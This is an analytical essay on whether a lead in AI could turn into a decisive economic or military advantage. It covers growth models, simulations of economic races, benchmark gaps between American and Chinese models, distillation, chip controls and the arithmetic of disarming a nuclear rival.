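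Christiano accepted part of the argument, agreeing that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time if progress accelerated. Kokotajlo quotes this concession in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, where he reassesses his own essay, and suggests that the two of them had misunderstood each other. He had imagined a company gaining control of the American government through lobbying, activism and "some skullduggery", rather than fighting the United States.

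### Ideas and time

The mistake Kokotajlo found was one that, as far as he could tell, none of his critics had noticed. He had measured the leader's advantage in private ideas and then treated it as a fixed number of years. If the leader has *H* ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains *r* ideas a year, the clock-time lead is

$$L = \frac{H}{r}$$

A leader with 30 private ideas is three years ahead of a follower that gains 10 ideas a year, but less than four months ahead of one that gains 100.

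Suppose a project needs 300 private ideas to defeat the rest of the world, which is a 30-year lead at the old pace. A leader with 30 ideas is three years ahead and has a tenth of what it needs. If progress becomes ten times faster, 300 ideas are a lead of only three years, as Kokotajlo had said. But the leader's 30 ideas are now a lead of less than four months, so it still has a tenth of what it needs. His original argument applied the speedup to the lead the project needed but not to the lead it had.

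Kokotajlo compares two projects that share nothing to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one starting three seconds after the other. The distance between the cars grows, but they stay three seconds apart. Likewise, the leader's advantage in ideas grows while its lead in time stays the same. If instead 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks dramatically.

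For example, suppose the leader starts 30 ideas ahead of the follower, and both get 90 new ideas a year from public research. Each year the leader also finds 12 ideas itself and the follower finds 8, and both keep these secret. After a year the leader's advantage has grown to 34 ideas, but the follower now gains 98 ideas a year and needs only about four months to gain 34. At this pace, a three-year lead would require an advantage of 294 ideas. The leader's advantage grows by four ideas a year, so reaching 294 would take another 65 years.

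Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century. One reader thought the error changed only the timings. Kokotajlo replied that it led to nearly the opposite conclusion, at least if progress is spread among many projects. He still thought a single company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30 per cent of the important research at the start of several years of rapid progress. He gave no calculation for that figure.

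### Three kinds of growth

A leader whose clock-time lead stays the same may still become much more powerful than its follower. Suppose two projects follow the same path half a year apart, and the leader is now 10 per cent more capable. With linear growth, capability rises by the same amount every year. With exponential growth, it rises by the same percentage. In the third case growth keeps accelerating, so that the first doubling takes two and a half years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Capability would then become infinite after five years. After *t* years, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is

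$$\text{linear: } \frac{5.5+t}{5+t} \qquad \text{exponential: } 1.1 \qquad \text{accelerating: } \frac{5.5-t}{5-t}$$

| Years from now | Linear | Exponential | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2.5 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.50 |
| 4.5 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 2.00 |
| 4.9 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 6.00 |
| 4.99 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 51.00 |

For most of the five years, it would be hard to tell from the size of the gap which kind of growth was under way, because nearly all the difference appears in the last few months.

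Nothing can become infinitely capable. Suppose growth stops when the leader is 500 times as capable as it was at the start, which happens a few days before the five years are up. The follower reaches the same level half a year later. In this case, the leader is more than ten times as capable as the follower for about five and a half months. Accelerating growth makes the leader's advantage very large, but that advantage lasts no longer than the lead it started with. In that time the leader has to build whatever it needs and win, and factories may not speed up as much as research does.

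Exponential growth can also produce a large gap if it is fast enough. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, estimates how fast AI research effort would grow if the trends of early 2025 continued until AI was doing as much research as people. The computing power available for running AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the models were becoming about ten times more efficient to run each year, so AI research effort would grow about 25-fold a year. At that rate, a half-year lead gives a constant fivefold advantage in research effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, so the same lead gives an advantage of about 2 per cent.

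Five times the effort would probably not produce five times the discoveries, because some experiments can't be hurried. The paper predicts faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in drug development. The fivefold figure is also based on the assumption that the follower will have as many chips in six months as the leader has now.

The gap can grow without limit only if each doubling of AI capability takes less time than the last. This is what people usually mean by an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI research and so produces better AI. Suppose AI does all the research, so that doubling its capability also doubles the research effort. Later improvements are usually harder to find. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much effort as the one before, it takes three-quarters as long. The doublings might then take 12 months, 9 months, just under 7 and so on, and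 any number of them would fit into four years. If each doubling requires exactly twice as much effort, they all take 12 months and growth is exponential. If each requires three times as much, they take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows.

Real AI research would have to keep meeting that condition for many doublings, without running short of chips, electricity or data. The leader would also have to keep its discoveries from the follower, or the half-year gap between them would shrink.

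### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A country might become dominant without attacking anyone if its economy grew much faster than all the others. Tom Davidson of Forethought examines this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* (2025). When all economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same. Davidson thinks that AI able to do all human work, including physical work, could make growth accelerate, because a country could spend its output on more AI workers, which would produce more output. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much.

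He gives the example of a country whose economy is 50 per cent larger than its rival's. At today's growth rate of about 3 per cent, that is a 14-year lead. If both countries follow the same accelerating path, the lead stays at 14 years. Once economies double every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large. The example assumes that the follower stays 14 years behind even when growth is faster. If the follower could copy enough to cut the lead to two years, the leader's economy would be only twice as large.

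Trade makes it harder for one country to pull away. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading, other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. Davidson therefore thinks a country or bloc would need more than half of world output before it could pull away. He considers this plausible for the United States because Britain's share rose from 1 per cent to 8. A similar eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's would give the United States about 72 per cent of the total. But he says Britain's rise happened during the Industrial Revolution, while his figures run from 1500 to 1900 and so include more than two centuries before the revolution began.

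Davidson finds the objection that followers can copy the leader fairly convincing. An American AI company would make the most money by selling its services wherever there were factories and workers, including Germany. German factories would then build the new machines, and German engineers could learn from them. The US government could ban such sales, but American companies would lose a great deal of money. He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks a group of allies is the most likely to try this, by extending export controls against authoritarian countries.

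In the discussion below the essay, a commenter who is evidently Kokotajlo argued that copying would not speed up as much as invention. German engineers would still take months or years to dismantle a product and work out how to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Davidson replied that German engineers would have AI too, whereas Kokotajlo had been assuming that only one side had superhuman AI. Davidson then granted that if AI progress became explosive, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, thinking four times as fast. But he argued that Germany would get about equally good AI once that burst ended, and that Germany might then have time to catch up if the economic boom still had years to run.

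Davidson thinks a company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but still finds it "surprisingly plausible". Suppose a company has a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion worth of machines and factories, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion worth. To overtake the rest of the world in nine months, the company would have to double its machines and factories every month. Davidson had estimated that doubling would take about a year at first, but later added that it might be faster because the company's AI could be much more advanced by then. The government would also have to choose not to intervene.

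### Simulating an economic race

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, tested how often a head start turns into lasting economic dominance. His model tracks the gaps between a leading bloc and a follower in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and the hardware they have to run it. The leader gets a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, which then fades. Sytsma ran 4,000 combinations of assumptions and checked whether the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the blocs start with equal incomes, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to reach that threshold.

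Between 39 and 62 per cent of the simulations reached the 100-fold gap, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. In about 20 per cent, the two blocs converged. In the rest, the gap was still growing after 20 years, but the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer.

Sytsma identifies three routes to a 100-fold gap. The first is an intelligence explosion, in which better AI directly speeds up AI research. The second is a development flywheel, in which a bloc that uses AI widely learns how to improve it, and the improved AI is useful in more places. In the third, the leader spends its extra income on data centres and chips, which let it use and improve AI faster than the follower can.

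The flywheel can widen a gap even if each part of it would shrink by itself. Let *x* be the gap in AI quality and *z* the gap in use, both measured as logarithms. With plenty of hardware, and after the head start has faded, they change at the rates

$$\dot{x} = \lambda_x x + \beta z, \qquad \dot{z} = \rho x + \lambda_z z$$

The two *λ*s say how fast each gap would grow or shrink if the other had no effect on it. The other numbers, *β* and *ρ*, say how strongly each gap feeds the other. If both *λ*s are negative, the gaps still grow when

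$$\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$$

Suppose each gap would shrink by itself at 20 per cent a year, so that the right side is 0.04. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, the left side is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If they are both 0.3, the left side is 0.09 and the leader pulls away.

The flywheel alone hardly ever produced a 100-fold gap, mostly because a shortage of hardware soon limited wider use of AI. Of the 2,024 simulations that reached that gap, 1,942 included an intelligence explosion, 80 depended on reinvestment in hardware, and two relied on the flywheel alone.

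The result of 39 to 62 per cent depends heavily on its assumptions. Sytsma chose *λ*ₓ at random between −0.30 and 0.50, and any value above zero makes a lead in AI quality self-reinforcing. About 62 per cent of the simulations therefore included an intelligence explosion by assumption. Roughly 78 per cent of those reached the 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the others. Someone who gave an intelligence explosion only a 20 per cent chance would get an overall figure of about 20 per cent from the same simulations.

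The upper limit of 0.50 also looks too high. Sytsma bases it on an estimate by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson that automating AI research would make software improve three to six times as fast. From this he calculates that the leader would improve faster than the follower by about 0.5 a year on his logarithmic scale. But he then uses that number as the rate at which the gap compounds. The two give the same growth only when the leader's AI is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. If the leader's AI starts 65 per cent better, after five years it would be 20 times as good with a constant difference of 0.5 a year, but more than 400 times as good if the gap compounded at that rate.

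Sytsma presents the results as a description of how such a race could work, not as a forecast. The model assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and that it stays under control. It also assumes that followers copy no faster when they are further behind, even though they have more to copy. Sytsma notes that changing this last assumption would make runaway gaps less common and keep some of the other gaps finite. In a shorter account, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, he adds that the model leaves out alliances and other countries, and measures income rather than military or political power.

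Even in the simulations that reached a 100-fold gap, the leader took a median of about 10 years to get there with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. Sytsma also simulated a follower that began to obstruct the leader's research and hardware supply once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest obstruction prevented the 100-fold gap in 93 per cent of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only about 12 per cent of those with one.

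### How much would automation speed up AI research?

The conclusions of the study and both Forethought papers depend on how much AI can speed up its own improvement. If AI automates only part of the research, the work people still have to do limits the speedup.

If AI takes over a share *f* of the work and does it instantly, while people do the rest as fast as before, research speeds up by a factor of

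$$S = \frac{1}{1-f}$$

If AI did a quarter of the work, research would become only a third faster. AI would have to do half the work to double the speed of research, and 90 per cent to reach the tenfold speed-up at the bottom of Christiano's range. AI systems also take time to do their share, and people have to check it, so the speed-up from each share would be smaller.

Companies would probably automate the easiest work first, and the remaining tasks might include the ones that delay everything else. But the formula also means that automating the last part of the work speeds up research the most. Going from 0 to 50 per cent automated doubles the speed of research, and so does going from 90 to 95 per cent.

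The early stages of automation would therefore extend a leader's lead only slightly, even if no rival had similar tools. Suppose AI's share of one company's research rose steadily from zero to a quarter over six months, and AI did its part instantly. The company would complete about seven months' worth of research in that time, gaining about one month on its rivals.

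## How large are the leads in AI, and what wears them down?

Gaining a month would matter, because the leading AI companies are often only weeks apart. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score for each AI model. GPT-4, made by the American company OpenAI, had the top score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Another 17 models held the top score in turn between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks, and none kept it for 100 days.

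The median lead of seven weeks is for individual models, and a company's lead can last longer. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported 17 changes of leader, but in several of them a company's new model replaced its own earlier one. OpenAI's o1 took over from o1-mini in December 2024, and together they led for 194 days. By Epoch's dates and scores, OpenAI also led from June 2025 to June 2026, except for about three weeks in late 2025 when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead.

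But these leads were very thin. In June 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Claude Fable 5, from its American rival Anthropic, scored 161.0. The top score had risen by about 11 points between August 2025 and April 2026, so a gap of 0.3 points equals about a week of progress. It is also far smaller than the margin of error. Rankings also differ on who is in front. In September 2026 the company Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third on its own index. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* calls the contest between OpenAI and Anthropic "too close to call".

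### Open-weight models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models closed and sell access to them. So the gap between the best closed and open-weight models is roughly the leaders' lead over everyone else with enough computers.

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch's index, behind the leading models since January. An earlier Epoch estimate was three months and 7 points. The four-month and 8-point figures don't match well, because Epoch compares 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

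The mismatch arises because a lag in months usually looks backwards. In yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the lag of a model released on date *D* is

$$\text{lag} = D - T$$

where *T* is the date on which a closed model first scored at least as well. By this measure GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was 3.4 months behind. It scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index, about the same as a version of GPT-5 from March. But Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60, and the lag does not reflect that at all. When a leader makes a sudden jump, the gap in points grows at once, while the lag in months stays the same until followers have had time to match the jump or fail to. The leader's clock-time lead depends instead on when its rivals reach 60.

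The lag also depends on the test. Here are some estimates for 2026.

| What was compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, Epoch's index, average from January to May | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, Artificial Analysis's index | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2, Epoch's index | 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight models, visual reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months |

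The seven-month figure for GLM-5.2 comes from comparing its score in Epoch's table with that of Gemini 3 Pro, the first closed model to score higher. The furniture result is from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The cyber estimate comes from the British government's AI Security Institute, whose *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also found that the lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025, so open-weight models were catching up.

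AISI's result covers only cyber skills, and results vary even within that field. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The test measured how far a model could get in turning each flaw into a working attack. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models and failed at the hardest levels.

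### The United States and China

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so these lags are also a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States. Published estimates of that gap as a percentage vary widely. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said it had "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead in March (Business Today, *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October the state-owned newspaper China Daily put it at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). But by late November the best Chinese model scored 28 per cent less than the best American one on Artificial Analysis's index.

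Some percentages used to measure leads in AI mean very little. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites Stanford's 2025 report, which found that the American lead fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. The report used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. The site turns their votes into ratings like those in chess. On a rating of about 1,400, 1.7 per cent is 24 points, which means that people preferred the American model about 53 per cent of the time. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would shrink to 1 per cent, though people would prefer the American model exactly as often.

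AI leads are better measured in months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published by Tom's Hardware in late November 2026, cites an Epoch estimate that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's model from August, was six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In September, the software organisation Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were three to six months behind. The Tom's Hardware article forecasts that the gap could grow to nine months if Chinese companies lose access to chips and to the outputs of American models. Six or seven months is probably the best estimate for late 2026, although it rests on one pair of models and Anthropic has since released a stronger model.

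The gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed and widened quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index when it was released in July 2026. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that it had fallen to ninth by mid-September, as Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI released new models. The gap would therefore have looked much smaller in the week of a big Chinese release than it did two months later.

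### What benchmarks miss

Benchmarks can make followers seem closer to the leaders than they are. Epoch AI acknowledges that its index overestimates some models because developers can tune them to do well on particular tests, and it mentions some evidence of this among open-weight models. Artificial Analysis now keeps some of its test material secret to make tuning harder. Chinese models fell slightly further behind after it changed its tests in the autumn. Their developers may have tuned them to the old tests, or the models may be worse at one of the new tests, which measures how often a model makes things up.

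Public rankings also leave out models that companies have built but not released. Fortune (2026) reported the existence of Anthropic's Mythos in March, but at the end of May only a select group could use it, because it could find and exploit flaws in software. Epoch's table lists an early version of Mythos without a score, so OpenAI led the public index that spring while Anthropic had a powerful unranked model. If a company uses a new model itself for three months before selling it, its real lead may be three months longer than the public one, unless its rivals are doing the same.

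A benchmark also measures one copy of a model, not how many copies its owner can run. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites an estimate that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China. If both countries had equally good models, a benchmark would show no gap, but the United States could run about ten times as many copies.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, the model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that alarmed investors in January 2025. They think the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. On this view, Chinese companies caught up on tests well over a year before they had much to offer paying customers.

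### Published research and people

Researchers have traditionally published their methods, and some companies publish whole models. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that developers released 65.7 per cent of new foundation models (large general-purpose models) openly in 2023, up from 44.4 per cent in 2022. That count is weak evidence about the most advanced models, which the leading American companies keep closed.

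But followers can learn from closed models too. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* recounts that it took more than a year for an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3, to match GPT-4. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering. It hid most of that reasoning from users and did not publish the method. Only four months later, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model of the same kind that was capable but had not completely caught up. Knowing that the approach worked seems to have been a large part of what DeepSeek needed. DeepSeek then published its own method, so other followers did not have to work it out themselves.

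People carry knowledge between companies, as Samuel Slater carried the design of English cotton mills to Rhode Island. Contracts and trade secret law can stop researchers from handing over documents, but not from using their experience in a new job. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* supports the claim that people spread knowledge by noting that 47 per cent of top AI researchers in 2022 had taken their first degree in China. That is weak evidence that knowledge moves to China, since many of those researchers worked in the United States.

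Meta is a better example. In April 2025 its Llama 4 Scout, the smaller of two new models, scored 130.5 on Epoch's index, while OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1. Meta then spent heavily to hire researchers from OpenAI, Google and other rivals. A year later its Muse Spark scored 154.6, about three points behind the leader. Meta also bought many chips, so the new staff don't account for all of the improvement, but money alone had not kept it near the front before.

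### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. A follower can open accounts with the leader's service, ask the leader's model a large number of questions, and train its own model to give similar answers. This saves the follower much of the cost of hiring experts to write examples or of training its model to find good answers by trial and error.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek using distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. On 8 September the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of malicious, targeted extraction of abilities from American models. Several leading Chinese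 companies deny that distillation explains their progress.

The accusers have a stake in the matter. Anthropic sells to many of the same customers as these companies, and has called the prospect of the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI one of the greatest threats to a good outcome. But the accusation is plausible, because distillation is cheap and hard to detect, and American companies have worked hard to block it. It is harder to tell how much of China's progress comes from distillation.

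A company that only copied the leader's models could never overtake it. If the leader keeps a model private for three months and the follower needs four more months to collect its outputs and train on them, the follower will always be at least seven months behind. Yet NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Kimi K3 topped Arena's coding leaderboard within hours of its release, the first Chinese model to do so. Copying alone can't easily explain this, even if Arena's voters reward answers that look good as well as answers that work.

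Kimi K3 did poorly on cyberattacks, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may be the reason. American companies try to stop their public models from helping with attacks, so a follower would find few good answers to collect. A follower may therefore come close to the leader on ordinary tasks but stay far behind on the ones that matter most in a conflict.

### Theft

A thief who copies a closed model's parameters gets the whole model at once, including abilities that its owner hides from the public. Even a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and would fit on a portable drive. The leader's lead on that model would shrink to the time the thief needed to get it running.

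There is much less public evidence of theft than of distillation. In 2023 somebody leaked Meta's first LLaMA model, which Meta had meant only for approved researchers, and developers soon built many other models from it. The same year a hacker stole details of OpenAI's technology but was not reported to have taken a model. A successful theft might never become public, so the lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring for the leaders. A thief would still need chips to run the model, and one with a tenth of the owner's chips could run about a tenth as many copies.

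### Cheaper training

The cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites an estimate that training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 in 2022, a fall of about 70 per cent a year. At that rate, a follower six months behind would pay 55 per cent of what the leader paid, and one a year behind would pay 30 per cent.

Epoch's figures suggest that followers save at least this much. DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scored 149.7, almost the same as GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier. Epoch thinks DeepSeek used about 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train it, around a seventh of its estimate for GPT-5, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Some of the saving may have come from distillation. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute points out in Sowetan's *As world debates AI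 risks, China closes tech gap with US* (2026) that American laboratories use enormous amounts of computing power to advance the frontier, and that Chinese developers can learn from the result.

Cheaper training makes it easy to match an old model, but the leader can use the same savings to train a better one. Cheaper training alone therefore puts a follower ahead only if the leader runs out of money or good ideas.

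### Chips

Controlling chip supply is the most obvious way to preserve a lead, because a chip can't be copied like a model or memorised like a method. The United States stops Chinese companies from buying many of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. For years those companies got round this partly by renting chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware reports that the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on such rentals in autumn 2026. This left data centres in the region with spare capacity, and Z.ai reportedly delayed new models because it could not get enough chips.

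Chinese companies might have progressed even faster between 2022 and mid-2026 with better chips, so their progress doesn't prove that the controls failed, though it is often taken as proof. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out that DeepSeek trained its early 2025 models on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first American rules. But the controls were never fully in force as long as Chinese companies could rent the best chips abroad. The new rental rules are a fairer test, but American companies strengthened their defences against distillation at about the same time. If the gap keeps growing, it will be difficult to tell which measure was responsible.

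The controls also give Chinese companies a reason to stop depending on American chips. DeepSeek is moving its software to chips from the Chinese company Huawei. American and British control of uranium ore in the 1940s similarly slowed the Soviet Union until it found other sources. Advanced chips are much harder to make than uranium ore is to find, so the chip controls may hold China back for longer.

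China's shortage of chips may matter more in future than it has so far. As long as people do most AI research, a clever team can make up for having fewer chips. If AI systems take over the research, the number of chips will determine how many AI researchers a country can run, and a tenfold advantage in chips will matter far more than it did when DeepSeek trained R1.

### Secrecy and revenue

Leading companies hide more than they used to, including how their models reason. In October 2026 Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation. The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek had to deal with such obstacles. A company could prevent distillation completely by releasing nothing, but then it would have no customers.

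A leading AI company needs money from customers and investors to pay for its next model. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion from investors. Tech Brew reported that its revenue was running at $47 billion a year, up from $4 billion the previous July. That put it ahead of OpenAI, at an estimated $30 billion to $33 billion a year. American AI companies raised $286 billion in private funding in 2025, more than 20 times as much as Chinese companies disclosed, although a Stanford report warns that this comparison leaves out much of the Chinese state's support.

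Revenue can therefore keep American companies ahead of Chinese ones, but it did not protect OpenAI from Anthropic, which was earning much less in 2025. Cheap open-weight models also threaten that revenue. If these models can do most of what customers want for a fraction of the price, the leaders will have to earn their revenue from the rest, during the few months when only their newest models can do it.

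An American leader would also have to hold off many Chinese companies at once. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. In June 2026, Epoch's scores for the best models from Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek were all within four points of one another, so crippling any one of these companies would have set China back by only a month or two.

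### "Too far ahead for anyone to catch up"

In 2023 Anthropic told potential investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Amadori and colleagues quote this statement, which TechCrunch reported, as an example of the belief that a lead in AI will reinforce itself. Anthropic was asking these investors for money, so it had an obvious reason to suggest that they could join the race only then.

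Anthropic's prediction has not come true so far. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each had the best model on some ranking between late 2025 and late 2026. Meta went from well behind to third place. Chinese developers stayed within several months of the leaders, despite having far fewer chips. Anthropic itself was behind OpenAI when it made the prediction and has since caught up.

Anthropic's defenders could reply that "subsequent cycles" means the models of 2027 and later, so it is too early to judge, and that Anthropic wrote of companies in the plural. Every model that led Epoch's index up to June 2026 came from an American company, and the gap with China seems to have grown since the summer. If the same few companies are still in front in 2028 and everyone else is two years behind, the prediction will look much better. But those companies would share the lead, and any of them could stop the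 others from shutting it out.

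## Could an AI lead be turned into power over a nuclear-armed rival?

The United States probably leads China in AI by six or seven months. This lead would matter much more if the United States could turn it into military power, but China has hundreds of nuclear weapons and Russia has thousands. To force either country out of the race, a leader would have to disarm it or make threats that a nuclear-armed government could not resist.

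Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, thinks a country could gain power over a nuclear-armed rival once it had superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. His 2024 essay Situational Awareness describes billions of automated scientists producing a century of military progress in less than ten years. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the coalition's technological lead over Iraq in 1991. In his scenario, better sensors would find submarines and mobile missile launchers, millions of mouse-sized drones would sabotage them, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He thinks a lead of a few months might be enough if AI improved itself very quickly, because the leader could shut down its rivals' armed forces by hacking them.

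If progress were ten times as fast as normal, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, about the gap Aschenbrenner sees between the coalition and Iraq in the Gulf War. A six-month lead would equal that gap only if progress were 40 to 60 times as fast as normal. The Gulf War is also a poor guide to a war with China, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and made mistakes that the coalition could exploit with its weapons.

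*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes a more modest case that doesn't depend on superintelligence or even on better robots. Pimpale expects AI to do most of the engineering and office work that makes military hardware expensive, which might cut the hardware's cost to a tenth by the mid-2030s. The leader could then afford enough satellites, underwater drones and interceptors to disarm a rival whose costs had not fallen.

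### From research to weapons

AI has already greatly sped up some research. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, gives the example of AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of predictions for the most complex proteins rose from about 14 to 32 per cent. At that rate, researchers would not have matched the accuracy AlphaFold reached in 2020 until the 2070s.

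But AlphaFold had plenty of data to learn from, and researchers could check its answers. A submarine detector has to work at sea, against crews trying to avoid it. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon adds that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, and thousands of small decisions by people with different goals, before an army can use it.

Generous and his co-authors knew of no AI breakthrough that threatened American military superiority, but they warn that another country would keep one secret and worry that the United States could not respond in time. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade, and the first of the navy's new Columbia-class missile submarines, begun in 2020, is due in 2031. The same delays would make it hard for the United States to exploit its own breakthrough. A six-month lead would be of little use to a country that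 takes 11 years to build a submarine, unless AI also sped up its shipyards or the advantage came from software.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times as fast by 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress. Before the last of the 12 Columbia-class submarines went on its first patrol, the science of finding submarines would be 50 years beyond what planners had expected at the end of that submarine's service. The example shows how badly a long-term plan could go wrong, but the tenfold speed is an assumption, and detectors based on the research would still have to be built and deployed. Jason Pruet also helped write the Los Alamos paper, so the two papers are not independent opinions.

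Pruet and his colleagues interviewed American national security experts, many of whom thought the armed forces' ability to absorb AI would matter more than the technology itself. Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary, compared the armed forces to someone at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". Armed forces can change much faster during a war. Ukraine, which had few military drones in early 2022, built more than a million in 2024. But by then Russia was also making them in huge numbers, so neither side kept a decisive lead.

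### The arithmetic of a disarming attack

Nuclear powers try to keep enough weapons hidden, moving or buried to strike back after a surprise attack. Strategists call this a second-strike capability. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think it is the main limit on what an AI leader could do to a rival. In an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, they described three ways an attacker could defeat it: destroy the weapons, cut off the people who order their use, or shoot down whatever the rival launched.

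Suppose a rival has 100 launchers and the attacker destroys each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is

$$P = p^{100}$$

For a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all, *p* has to be about 99.95 per cent.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
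| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.95% | 0.05 | 95% |

An attacker can improve its chances by aiming several weapons at each launcher. If each weapon had a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, four would all fail only once in 10,000 times, and an attack on 100 launchers would destroy them all 99 per cent of the time. But extra weapons are no use against a launcher the attacker has not found. If it has a 98 per cent chance of finding each launcher, its chance of destroying all 100 is at most 13 per cent.

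Real failures would not be independent, which could make the attack easier. Suppose the attacker relied on a single sensor network with a 95 per cent chance of finding every launcher and a 5 per cent chance of missing them all. The attacker would have the same 95 per cent chance of complete success without needing 99.95 per cent reliability against each launcher. But if the network failed, all 100 launchers would be left to retaliate. The attacker also could not be sure the risk was only 5 per cent. As Fearon points out, nobody can rehearse such an attack, so any estimate would depend on simulations built with incomplete information.

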